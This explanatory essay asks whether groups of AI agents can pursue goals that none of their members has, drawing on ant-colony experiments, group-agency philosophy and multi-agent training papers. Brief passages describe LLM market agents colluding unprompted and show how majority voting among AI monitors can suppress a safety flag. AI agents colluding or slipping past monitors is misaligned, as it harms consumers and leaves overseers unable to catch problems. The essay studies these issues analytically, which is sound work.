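# Whether groups of AI agents can pursue goals that none of their members has

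## What ant colonies do that single ants do not, and the AI systems compared with them

Group agency is the idea that a group can have aims and make choices as a group, and that these may differ from those of its members. Philosophers have discussed it for companies, courts and states, and biologists for insect colonies. More recently, the question has come up about software. A language model is a program that answers text with text. An agent is a language model running in a loop that can act, for instance by searching the web or running code. Many AI systems now consist of several agents, or of many calls to one model, each working partly on what the others produce. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can pursue a goal that none of its members has. Some think the goal can belong to the group itself. Others attribute it to the designers or to particular members, and still others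 treat a goal as part of a description that an observer finds useful.

Ant colonies are a good place to start because experimenters can give the same problem to a colony and to a single ant taken from it. Most of this work uses *Temnothorax*, a genus whose colonies are small, often around a hundred workers, and live in rock cracks or hollow acorns. These nests break easily, which forces the colony to move. In the laboratory, the experimenter takes the roof off the nest, offers one or more new nests, and records where the ants go and how long the move takes. The ants prefer a dark cavity with a narrow entrance, so experimenters can make a nest "good" or "poor" by changing its light with a red filter or the size of its entrance with a drill. When biologists write that a colony chose a nest, they mean that nearly all the ants, with the queen and the brood, ended up in it.

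### How a colony compares nests that no ant compares

Scouts leave the broken nest and inspect whatever cavities they find. A scout that accepts a cavity may go back and slowly lead one nestmate to it, which biologists call a tandem run. Ants build up in the cavity as some are led there and others find it themselves. Once a scout meets enough nestmates inside, she stops leading and starts carrying nestmates and brood across, which is about three times as fast. The number of ants that triggers this switch is the quorum. Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015), in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, report that a scout needs about two minutes to judge whether a quorum is present, based on how often she runs into nestmates. In the 44 moves they watched, carrying began when the new nest held between 4 and 18 ants, and larger colonies waited for more.

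In the simplest account of how a scout judges a cavity, she compares it only with a fixed standard of her own. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models this. Each simulated ant gets a threshold *a* from a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A poor nest has quality *b* = 4 and a good one *b* = 6. The ant perceives the quality with a random error *ε* and accepts the nest if *b* + *ε* > *a*. Otherwise she leaves and forgets it. With these numbers, which the researchers picked arbitrarily, ants accept the good nest on 76 per cent of visits and the poor one on 24 per cent. More ants therefore gather in the better nest, although none of them compares the two, and the model reproduces the main patterns in three studies of real colonies.

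Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, then prevented individual living ants from comparing two nests. They put a radio tag half a millimetre across on every worker in six colonies, and fitted the entrances of two new nests, one dark and one light, with tag readers and small magnetic doors. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other nest's door stayed shut to her until the colony reached a quorum. Each colony also did a control run, a week earlier or later, in which the doors opened to any tagged ant.

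When the new nests were 45 cm apart, all three colonies moved into the good one, both with and without the restriction. When the nests were 10 cm apart, two of the three colonies split between them with the restriction, and all three did without it. The team attributes the splits to the doors, because a follower on a tandem run had to wait seven seconds outside and often wandered into the neighbouring nest. The median time until carrying began was 38 minutes in both conditions. Scouts that had seen the poor nest and found the good one shut kept searching, as the threshold rule predicts. They made about 4.3 further visits each, compared with 2.3 for scouts that got in.

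The experiment tested only six colonies, and the doors changed little because even in the control runs only 13 of the 115 active scouts visited both nests. Most of the colony's information came from ants that had seen just one. The experiment is good evidence that a colony can choose a nest without ants that compare the options. It doesn't show whether such ants help when the choice is harder or the colony is in less of a hurry, a possibility that Robinson and her co-authors raise.

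### Long menus and decoys

Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, studied cognitive overload, the worsening of decisions as options multiply. They offered lone ants and whole colonies either two nests or eight, half of them unsuitable in each case. Lone ants choosing among eight nests picked a good one 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance (Zielinski, *Ants’ hive mind*). Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight (ASU News, *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*). Each ant in a colony visited only one or two sites, so no ant had much to keep track of.

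Colonies and lone ants also differ in how long they take to choose a nest. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) offered a good nest alone, a poor nest alone, or both, to 90 colonies and 92 lone workers. When there were two nests to choose from, lone ants took longer to decide, while colonies took less time. The researchers explain this with two models from research on vertebrates. In a tug of war, the decision-maker waits until the evidence for one option exceeds the evidence for the other by some margin, which takes extra time. In a horse race, support for each option builds independently, and the first to reach a threshold wins. The decision time is then the smaller of two varying times, which is on average shorter than either. Lone ants behaved roughly as the tug of war model predicts, and colonies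 roughly as the horse race model predicts.

Lone ants evidently remember and compare nests, because they settled more slowly when offered two nests than when offered one. An ant with no memory, accepting or rejecting each nest as she came to it, would have settled faster with two, as the colonies did. The colonies' speed did not come from better judgement in this test, since lone ants ended up in the poor nest in about 16 per cent of two-nest trials and colonies in about 18 per cent. Sasaki and his co-authors caution that a worker ant almost never decides alone in nature and that evolution has not shaped her to do so, which applies to all of these comparisons.

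Decoys test whether preferences are consistent. If a buyer is torn between two flats, seeing a third that is similar to the second but plainly worse should not affect the choice, yet people in such experiments often shift towards the second. This violates a principle economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. Sasaki and Pratt note in the abstract for their talk *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals in ants* (2011) that researchers keep finding such violations in humans and other animals, and that many explanations point to limits on how much information an animal can process.

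An inferior decoy nest can sway a lone *Temnothorax* worker's choice between two other nests, but it has much less effect on colonies. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which 26 colonies divided about equally between two nests and continued to do so after the experimenters added an inferior decoy. The simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* offer a reason. An inferior third option changed some simulated scouts' choices but not the group's preference between the other two.

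Colonies do not always make better decisions than lone ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, varied how far two nests differed in quality. Colonies picked the better nest more often than lone ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. The explanation is recruitment, a form of positive feedback in which ants already at a site bring more ants to it. This feedback combines many weak impressions, which helps when the nests are nearly alike. When the choice is easy, a lone ant that looks at both nests will rarely go wrong, while a few early recruits can lock a colony into the worse one.

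### The quorum as a dial between speed and accuracy

An ant colony whose brood is exposed needs to find a new nest quickly. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, found that colonies choose a nest faster in harsh conditions than in benign ones, but choose less well. The colonies had discovered all the alternatives before they began to move, so their errors came from choosing among the nests rather than from failing to find the better one. In harsh conditions, scouts use a lower quorum, which means they start carrying nestmates to a new nest after meeting fewer ants there.

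A small calculation shows why a lower quorum should reduce accuracy. Suppose each arriving ant goes to the good nest with probability 0.6 and to the poor one with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and the colony chooses the first nest to hold a quorum of *Q* ants. With *Q* = 1 the colony picks the good nest 60 per cent of the time. With *Q* = 3 this rises to 68 per cent, but the colony needs between three and five arrivals. With *Q* = 10 it rises to 81 per cent, but the colony needs between ten and nineteen. Real ants recruit each other, so the true numbers will differ, but a higher quorum still takes longer to fill and improves accuracy by pooling more ants' choices.

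In *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues describe both brains and colonies as separate populations, of neurons or of ants, that accumulate evidence for rival options until one population reaches a threshold. In both, a higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. Colonies differ in that each scout applies her own threshold, and the colony's balance between speed and accuracy results from the combined behavior of its scouts.

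The quorum also lets a colony average a nest's quality over time. Franks, Stuttard and colleagues gave colonies a choice between a steadily mediocre nest and one that the researchers switched between good and poor every few minutes by adding and removing a filter. Colonies chose the changing nest with probability 0.81 when it was good three quarters of the time, 0.48 when it was good half the time and 0.33 when it was good a quarter of the time. Only the difference between 0.81 and 0.33 was statistically reliable. No ant needs to calculate an average. Ants collect in the nest while it is dark and leave while it is bright, so the number inside reflects the nest's quality over time.

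Later comparisons with AI borrow this picture of a dial, so the gaps in the evidence for it matter. In those same 44 moves, colonies that used a larger quorum did not take measurably longer to reach it. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, tested ten colonies, which chose more accurately when the two nests differed in three features than when they differed in one, with no reliable change in the time taken. In the simulations of *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, sending out more scouts could make the colony both faster and more accurate, and a trade-off appeared only under a combination of settings that included a small quorum. A group that decides faster has therefore not necessarily given up accuracy or adjusted anything.

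### When the group's preference depends on the menu

Feedback has another drawback, which Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modeled mathematically in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. In their model, commitment to an option rises as individuals join it and falls as individuals leave at a constant rate. The share of newcomers an option attracts grows more than proportionally with the number already there, as when animals follow a crowd. The strength of the feedback depends on the flow, the number of individuals making a choice per unit of time.

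Below a critical flow the model has one stable outcome, in which the best option holds a small lead. Above it there are several, and the group may settle firmly on the best option or on a worse one, depending on where the early arrivals went. Decisions are best close to the critical flow. But the critical flow rises with the number of options, so a strength of feedback that suits two options is wrong for three. In one example 96 per cent of the group commits to the better of two options. When a third option is added that is no better than the second, the best option's share falls to 36 per cent, with 32 per cent at each of the others, and an outsider who watched both choices would conclude that the group had no settled preference.

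This result comes from a model, and Nicolis and colleagues do not expect *Temnothorax* to behave this way. Tandem running recruits ants only in proportion to the number already recruiting, which makes the feedback weak and the preferences stable. They contrast the ants with the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell whose feeding tubes reinforce themselves strongly and whose preferences among foods do shift when more foods are added. On this account, the colony's preferences are consistent because its ants influence one another weakly, and a group whose members copied one another more strongly would lose that consistency. Even with weak feedback, colonies do not always agree on a nest. In the 2018 timing experiments, 6 of 44 colonies facing two nests failed to settle in one.

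### Four kinds of AI system

A *component* is one model call, agent or module inside a larger AI system, and corresponds to the ant. The *system level* is the behaviour of all the components together, described as a whole, and corresponds to the colony. Something is *goal-directed* if it reaches the same outcome by different routes when circumstances change, so that its behaviour can be predicted from the outcome. A stone rolling downhill is not goal-directed, because it stops at a wall instead of going round it.

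By that definition a house-hunting colony is goal-directed. It reaches the good nest even when doors stop its scouts from comparing nests, and it can pick a good nest 120 cm away over a poor one 30 cm away, although the poor one is quicker to find. Ants that carry large objects together are another example. IFLScience's *Watch ants outsmart humans in the piano movers puzzle* describes a study in which large teams did better than single ants at getting a load through a maze, partly because a moving team keeps its direction for a while. This short-term memory is stored in the alignment of the carriers.

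The AI systems in question come in four kinds, and the ant comparison fits them unequally well.

In an *ensemble*, several models, or several samples of one model, answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. For example, a program gives a model the same arithmetic problem twenty times and returns the most common answer. The samples resemble scout ants that never meet. A program outside them counts the answers and applies any rule for when to stop sampling.

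A *pipeline* has components in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before. One call might pull the dates and sums out of a contract, the next write a summary from them, and the last check the summary against the contract. An early mistake carries through to later components, which can catch it only if their task includes looking for it. Ant colonies have little that corresponds to a pipeline.

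An *orchestrated swarm* has a lead agent, the orchestrator, that creates subagents, gives them tasks and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from older designs in which a programmer fixes the team beforehand. The lead agent decides during the work how many subagents to create, and gives each one a role, an underlying model, tools and instructions. In one of the paper's tasks, the subagents search the web for separate pieces of information and the lead agent assembles the answers into a table. A *Temnothorax* colony has no equivalent of the lead agent, since no ant gathers the others' reports or hands out work.

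A *population* consists of many agents that interact without a lead agent. For example, shopping agents that each work for a different household might bargain with sellers' agents on one marketplace. A population is the closest match to an ant colony in structure, because any order has to come from the agents' interactions. It is a poorer match in motive, because the ants in a colony all need a sound nest soon, while shopping agents with different owners do not all need the same thing.

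Real products mix these kinds. A subagent in a swarm may itself be an ensemble, and a pipeline may end in a vote.

### Three questions

Three questions apply to each of these systems: does the whole pursue an outcome, does it adjust its balance of speed and accuracy, and do its parts lack either ability? A system can have one ability without the other. A program that draws two samples for an easy question and fifty for a hard one adjusts its balance of speed and accuracy, but it need not be pursuing an outcome. An agent that searches every folder for a missing file is pursuing an outcome, but it may work at the same pace whether or not anyone is waiting.

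Showing that a colony pursues a goal does not show that its members lack it. A colony seeks a good nest, but so does a lone worker, who carries the brood to a new home and, when offered two nests, usually picks the better one. The colony differs in ability, since it can choose well among eight nests or between two that are nearly alike, and a lone ant cannot. Tuning the quorum is partly an individual ability and partly a collective one, because each scout adjusts her own quorum to the conditions but can use it only when she has nestmates to count.

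Comparing groups of AI agents with single agents raises a further difficulty, because the group usually also gets more computing. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 points over eight tasks when it directed a swarm and 23.8 when it worked alone. Of the models in its subagent pool that were tested alone, the best averaged 24.4. These scores suggest that the swarm could do what none of its parts could, but a lead agent with several subagents also makes many calls where a lone agent may make few. A lone agent given the same amount of computing might close some of the gap.

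## The view that a group of AI agents can have a goal of its own

The fullest defence of this view is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, which deals with courts, committees and companies. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares such groups with machines. It defines an agent as something that has beliefs (internal states that represent how things are), has goals (states that represent how it would like things to be), and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. This definition doesn't require a brain. A company can keep its picture of the market in reports and its aims in a plan, and its staff can act on both.

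List does not count every group as an agent. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, as well as workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all use. The strikers and villagers coordinate and may share intentions, but he holds that only the individuals are agents. Members of a group agent can disagree. For example, a political party can act as one while its members fight over its direction.

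List's reason for taking group agents literally comes from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single agent that maximises profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players in a game. List argues that such explanations cannot do without the group's goals, and that when an explanation cannot do without something, people have provisional grounds for believing it is real, as they do with gravity. But if a historian could explain the Cold War just as well through the people in the two governments, the states' goals would be only a convenient shorthand. List and Pettit therefore need a reason why explanations based on individual members can fail, and they find one in how groups vote.

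### Three reviewers and one release

Suppose a company has three reviewer agents check each new version of a program. All three accept the company's rule, which is to release the version if it passes the tests and meets the specification, and otherwise to hold it back. The reviewers answer as follows.

| | The tests pass | The specification is met | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
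| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer follows the rule, but the majority answers break it. A group that adopts those answers believes that both conditions hold but refuses to release. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma.

Only four combinations of answers obey the rule. If the group accepts both premises, it must release the version, against the judgement of B and C. In the other three combinations, the group holds the version back and rejects at least one premise that two of the three reviewers accept. So any consistent position the group adopts includes at least one view that most of its members reject.

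The group can reach a consistent position by voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion, which here means releasing the version. Philosophers call this the premise-centred procedure. The group could instead vote only on the conclusion and hold the version back, but then it would have no shared reason to give, because a majority of the reviewers would say the test condition was met, and a majority would say the same of the specification condition.

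Neither procedure is always the more cautious one. In an example from Pettit's paper *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must grant a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. AI monitors could split in the same way. If one reports only a data leak, another reports only unauthorised code and a third reports neither, a program that takes a majority on each question will report no problem, although two of the three monitors would vote to stop the system.

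Such splits need not be rare. Suppose each reviewer accepts each premise with probability *p*, independently of the other reviewers and of the other premise. The release conflict arises only when one reviewer accepts both premises, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. Three reviewers can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)², or about 10 per cent when *p* is 0.8 and about 4 per cent when it is 0.9. Reviewers that run on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make the conflict less common.

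In the release case, the group at least agrees with reviewer A. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells an example of Pettit's in which the group agrees with none of its members. Three employees vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious enough, the measure effective enough and the loss of pay bearable. A majority accepts each criterion, but all three employees reject the sacrifice, which is possible only if each rejects a different criterion. If the group votes on the criteria, it will therefore accept a sacrifice that no member supports. The company with the reviewer agents could get the same result by adding a third condition, such as that the program's licences are in order. If each reviewer then objected to a different condition, the premise-centred procedure would release the program even though all three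 reviewers advised against it.

### What the group's view depends on

None of this requires a mind separate from the members. Once the company has set the procedure, the members' answers determine the group's answer. Philosophers say that the group's view supervenes on the members' views, meaning that it cannot change unless theirs do. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that in a rational group this dependence has to be "setwise". The group's judgement on one proposition depends on the members' judgements on many propositions, not just on that one.

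For example, suppose B and C had both accepted the specification and rejected the tests. The vote on release would still have been one to two, but the premise-centred group would now have held the version back, because most reviewers would have rejected the tests. So the reviewers' votes on release are not enough to predict what the group will do.

This supplies the reason missing from List's argument. The members' opinions of a plan may not explain why the group adopted it, even when every opinion is on record. Pettit concludes that a certain type of organisation gives groups a way of being minded that is "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". He insists that this is compatible with denying that any higher spirit absorbs individual minds.

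The members' views on the premises, together with the voting rule, still explain the group's decision, even though one cannot infer from the decision to release that the members favoured releasing. In a case this small, the group's view is therefore not indispensable in List's strict sense. It might become indispensable in an organisation with thousands of linked decisions, where nobody could trace each one back to the members. Such tracing is easier in systems of AI agents than in companies, because the agents' messages are usually text that a program can store, though few people would want to read the record of a large system.

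Making a decision is also not the same as having a goal. A program that counts the reviewers' answers and uploads the new version is not goal-directed, because it stops if the upload fails. But the company could have the program pass the group's decision to worker agents and instruct them to release the version, finding another way if one is blocked. These workers could even be fresh copies of the three reviewers. The system would then keep working towards a release that every reviewer had advised against.

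This seems to be the best case that List and Pettit's account offers for a goal at the system level, and a programmer could build it today. It goes further than the ant colonies, because a colony and a lone worker both seek a good nest, whereas here the reviewers and the system favour opposite outcomes. The obvious objection is that the worker agents now have the goal too, since the program gave it to them as an instruction.

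### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), starts from what a group of agents can do. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. Under the paper's "patchwork" hypothesis, general ability may instead appear first in a network of agents that each lack it.

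Their argument begins with the observation that single agents are uneven. An agent may reason at the level of a doctoral student on a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the surrounding software that steers a model through a type of task. Scaffolding that helps in one field may hurt in others, so agents become specialists. Standard communication protocols then let agents find one another and pass on work. Their example is a financial report that no agent in a group could produce alone. Agent A sends B to search for market news and company filings. C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary.

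Tomašev and colleagues also say that a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialist models and for software that routes each job to a suitable one. How soon general ability might emerge depends on how cheaply firms can connect agents to their work, and the paper notes that electricity and information technology took time to raise measured productivity. The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if someone introduced a better orchestrator into an existing network. People might miss it in either case, so the paper proposes signs to watch for in groups of agents.

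The premise that single agents are limited has weakened. The paper supports it by stating that most models could handle only software tasks shorter than three hours. METR, which measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The more a single agent can do, the less likely it is that a network reaches general ability first. The cost argument holds up better, because a firm may still prefer cheap specialists when a capable generalist exists. But the network would then save money without doing anything a single agent couldn't.

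Two of the advantages claimed for networks are also in some tension. One is that AI agents may coordinate well because they can be copies of one model, which reduces conflicts between their goals. The other is that a patchwork gets its ability from differences between agents. Copies with different tools and information can still divide up work, as in the financial report, but they share whatever gaps the model has.

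### From general ability to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that already have general ability. It describes four pathways from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. One pathway runs through groups of AGI agents, such as fully automated corporations. People might design these groups, or they might form through markets in AI services. Matija Franklin co-wrote both papers, and the second repeats much of the first's reasoning about the division of labour, so it provides little independent support.

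It does add a feedback loop, in which specialisation saves resources, the group uses the savings to grow, and a larger group has room for more specialists. It also expands on the first paper's brief point about management. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people, whereas an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. A large group could then plan and decide centrally.

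Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that little of this exists. They write that specialisation in present-day groups of AI agents is often superficial, because it consists of giving a generalist model a particular prompt, and that the gains often come from doing many things at once. They leave open how far groups built from one model can become more intelligent than their members.

### Does a more able network want anything?

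The hypothesis concerns what a network can do, which is different from having a goal. In the financial report example, the group of four can produce something that no member can, but the aim of producing it presumably came from whoever asked for the report. Agent A took on that aim and handed out parts of the work. The example doesn't require an aim that belongs to the network alone.

Tomašev and colleagues do make a claim about goals, writing that group agents "may possess representational and motivational states distinct from those of their constituents". They cite List and Pettit's book, and Genewein and colleagues repeat the claim with the same citation. List and Pettit allow for such groups, but their conditions for group agency don't include solving problems that are too hard for any member. List's strikers can do together what none could do alone, and he still denies that they form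 an agent.

Groups of AI agents can also produce a harmful pattern without having a goal as a group. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which language-model agents in a market divided up the goods among themselves or competed less, although nobody had told them to collude. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. The paper attributes the collusion to each agent's success at its own assigned objective, without reference to a group aim, and accordingly proposes rewards, penalties and monitoring to change each agent's incentives. A group goal would become a serious explanation if the sellers found new ways to keep prices high whenever a regulator blocked the old ones, and if their separate interests could not account for it.

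Genewein and colleagues offer one of several proposed ways to close the gap. They suggest that if AI becomes more efficient by specialising, agents will have to coordinate, and that group agency "may easily emerge" from this. Specialised agents would plausibly have to coordinate, but they could do so by buying and selling, as a baker and a miller do without forming an agent. Both papers describe markets of AI agents as a separate route to collective ability.

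Tomašev and colleagues come closer when they discuss networks that include people. They would still count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people only for narrow tasks and remained "solely responsible for setting the objectives". A network that set and pursued its own objectives would have a goal, but they don't claim that any network does this now.

List holds, more generally, that agency depends on how a thing is organised, whatever it is made of, and he regards group agents as a special case of AI whose hardware is social. If a company can be an agent because of its structure, so can a network of AI agents with the same structure. This is a good argument that group goals are possible in AI systems. On this view, the features to look for are a lasting record of what the group believes and aims at, a procedure that keeps the record consistent, and members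 that act on the record even when they would have judged differently.

AI systems fit this description unevenly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Group Agency*, members in List and Pettit's basic set-up either authorise the group to represent them or act "in full awareness" for its ends. A subagent told to extract the revenue figures from a filing does neither. List's three conditions from 2021 do not include members' awareness, so a swarm of such subagents could still qualify, though it would resemble a single mind with specialised parts more than a committee. In most swarms the lead agent keeps the record and resolves contradictions, so it is natural to attribute the goal to that agent. A population has no lead agent, but it often has nothing to keep its views consistent either. The reviewers avoid both difficulties because their premise-centred rule keeps the group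 consistent without putting any member in charge. They are a good example of the view, but a rather artificial one.

For people who hold this view, it matters in practice because it could affect who is held responsible for harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List thinks that AI systems could leave similar gaps in responsibility, and that treating some of these systems as responsible agents might fill the gaps. He does not treat such a gap as evidence that a system is an agent, since a hurricane is not an agent even though it can cause great damage for which no human is to blame.

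List also points out that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design an AI system and start it running. This difference limits what the voting results can prove. The results concern the relation between a group and its members, so they apply to the reviewer agents and the group they form, but not to the programmer who chose the premise-centred rule and may have wanted exactly the releases it produces.

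## The view that the goal belongs to the designers, the lead agent or the members

A second view holds that when a group of AI agents seems to have a goal of its own, the goal comes from its designers, its lead agent or its individual members. A person may have written the goal into a prompt or a training reward, or a lead agent may hold it and assign work to the others. The members may also be so alike that each would pursue the same goal alone. For example, a hundred copies of one model may look coordinated because they take the same shortcut on a hundred separate jobs, even though they did so without communicating.

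### Drexler's argument from services

On this view, a group can still do far more than its members. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that very high ability does not require a single agent. His basic unit is the service, a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing designs for a bridge, within a limited time and budget. Developing AI also consists of such tasks, so services could speed up the development of further services without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do whatever people asked, including creating new services, and would match the usual descriptions of superintelligence in ability, though none of them would need a plan for the world.

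Drexler also argues that joining agents together does not generally produce an agent. Economists describe a rational agent with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. There is no standard way to merge several agents' utility functions into one. In many cases in game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, rational players also reach a result that all of them like less than another possible result. List and Pettit could accept most of this, since they think a group becomes consistent only when it has a procedure that makes it so. Drexler argues that a large network of services can work without such a procedure.

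One reply is that single agents will outcompete collections of services anyway. Gwern Branwen, an essayist, had already made the economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016): a system that acts on its own conclusions is more useful than one that waits for a person at every step. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that people would eventually build unified agents, and that these would overtake a collection of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. The systems developers have built since then partly support each side. Current swarms mostly run on general models with narrow prompts, which favours the critics. But a subagent that exists for one subtask and ends when it reports back is a bounded service in Drexler's sense.

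Another reply is that bounded parts can add up to something unbounded. Suppose a firm sets up a management service to keep sales above last year's level, a task that never finishes. The management service can call on research, advertising and pricing services, each of which does a small job and stops. The whole system would then pursue sales by any available route, although nearly every part of it is bounded. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that services will be safe because they are bounded. But the goal here comes from the management service's instructions, so the example is consistent with the view that the goal has an ordinary source.

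The view is harder to defend if developers train a group by rewarding what it achieves together. Drexler's services each have their own task and measure of success, but a shared reward could in principle spread a goal across the members so that none of them has all of it.

### Training only the lead agent

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine what it does) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When several agents produce one result, the developers have to decide whose parameters to adjust. The result does not show how well each agent worked, because a group can succeed despite one agent's mistakes or fail because of them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

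Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works on or near this subject and sorted 48 of them by what receives the credit. Individual agents receive it in 23 works, roles such as planner or critic in 10, the lead agent in 8, and single turns or messages in the rest. Zhang picked the collection by hand, so the shares are only a rough guide to the field.

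In *E3-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) train only the lead agent, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). The lead agent proposes an intermediate objective, called a milestone, and then writes a plan that lists the subtasks, their dependencies, and the agent assigned to each. Independent subtasks run at the same time. The lead agent reads the results and either proposes another milestone or gives its answer. The parameters of the agents that carry out the subtasks, called executors, never change, and the training method treats these agents as part of the environment, much as it would treat a search engine.

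The training program scores a decision by returning to the point where the lead agent made it, having the agent decide again, and playing out the rest of the task. It repeats this to get several outcomes for each decision, then scores the outcomes in three ways.

The performance reward is the probability that a decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed every time in the same number of attempts. A decision that succeeded in its only attempt scores 0.83, one that succeeded in all four attempts scores 0.996, and one that never succeeded scores 0.5. The cost reward is positive when the work that followed a decision cost less than the work that followed the alternatives. The completeness reward is 1 if the plan was well formed and ran successfully, and 0 otherwise.

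On seven sets of test problems, from competition mathematics to web research, the system beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It also achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per unit of executor output as the best rival. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, accuracy fell only a little, but token use, a measure of how much text the executors generate, rose by 24 to 82 per cent. Most of the frugality that an observer of the finished system might attribute to the team therefore came from one term that the researchers wrote into a reward, and that reward changed only one model.

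The lead agent also learned when to send work to a weak, cheap executor and when to send it to a strong, expensive one. During training, the share it sent to the cheap executor rose from 59 to 75 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and fell from 55 to 32 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the executors with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, without retraining the lead agent. The system still scored highest on every test. On GAIA, a set of research questions that call for tools, it scored 45.7 per cent, compared with 43.1 for the best rival and 29.1 for GPT-5-mini working alone with tools. This would be expected if the lead agent holds the goal and the executors are means to it. But the margin over the best rival is small, and some of the rivals also had trained lead agents.

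Gao and colleagues did the reverse, keeping one pool of subagent models and changing the lead. The average score ranged from 25.2 with Qwen3-30b-a3b as lead to 50.5 with GPT-5.4. They barred the lead from using tools or solving the task itself and hid part of the task from it, so it could raise the score only by organising the subagents. With the weakest lead, the pool scored barely higher than its best model did alone. These scores measure ability, not aims, but they show how far one agent can determine what a swarm does.

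Gao and colleagues also improved a swarm without changing any parameters. They had a program extract useful skills, tricks and descriptions of the available models from earlier runs, and placed these in the lead agent's prompt, which raised scores on several kinds of task. So what a swarm learns from experience can be stored as text that its lead agent reads, and an instruction to pursue some goal could be stored in the same place.

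### Kimi's reward for working in parallel

Zhang describes Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented commercial case of a trained lead agent. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. As in E3-Orch, only the lead agent learns. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training method treats their outputs as observations. Moonshot's researchers say they froze the subagents because of the credit assignment problem and because training everything at once is unstable.

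The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term scores the quality of the final result. The parallel term rewards the lead agent for creating subagents. Moonshot added it because lead agents tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, which the researchers call serial collapse. But a lead agent rewarded for creating subagents can create many that do nothing useful. The finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the performance term.

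Moonshot also measures time in a way that favours working in parallel. The measure, called critical steps, divides a task into stages. Each stage counts the lead agent's own steps plus the steps of the slowest subagent in that stage:

critical steps = Σ over stages (lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the lead agent takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to combine their results. The agents take 54 steps, but only 32 are critical (1 + 30 + 1). Adding a fourth subagent that repeats the 10-step job leaves the number of critical steps at 32. Splitting the 30-step job between two subagents that take 15 steps each cuts the number to 17. The lead agent therefore gains by dividing the longest job, but not by adding subagents that do no new work.

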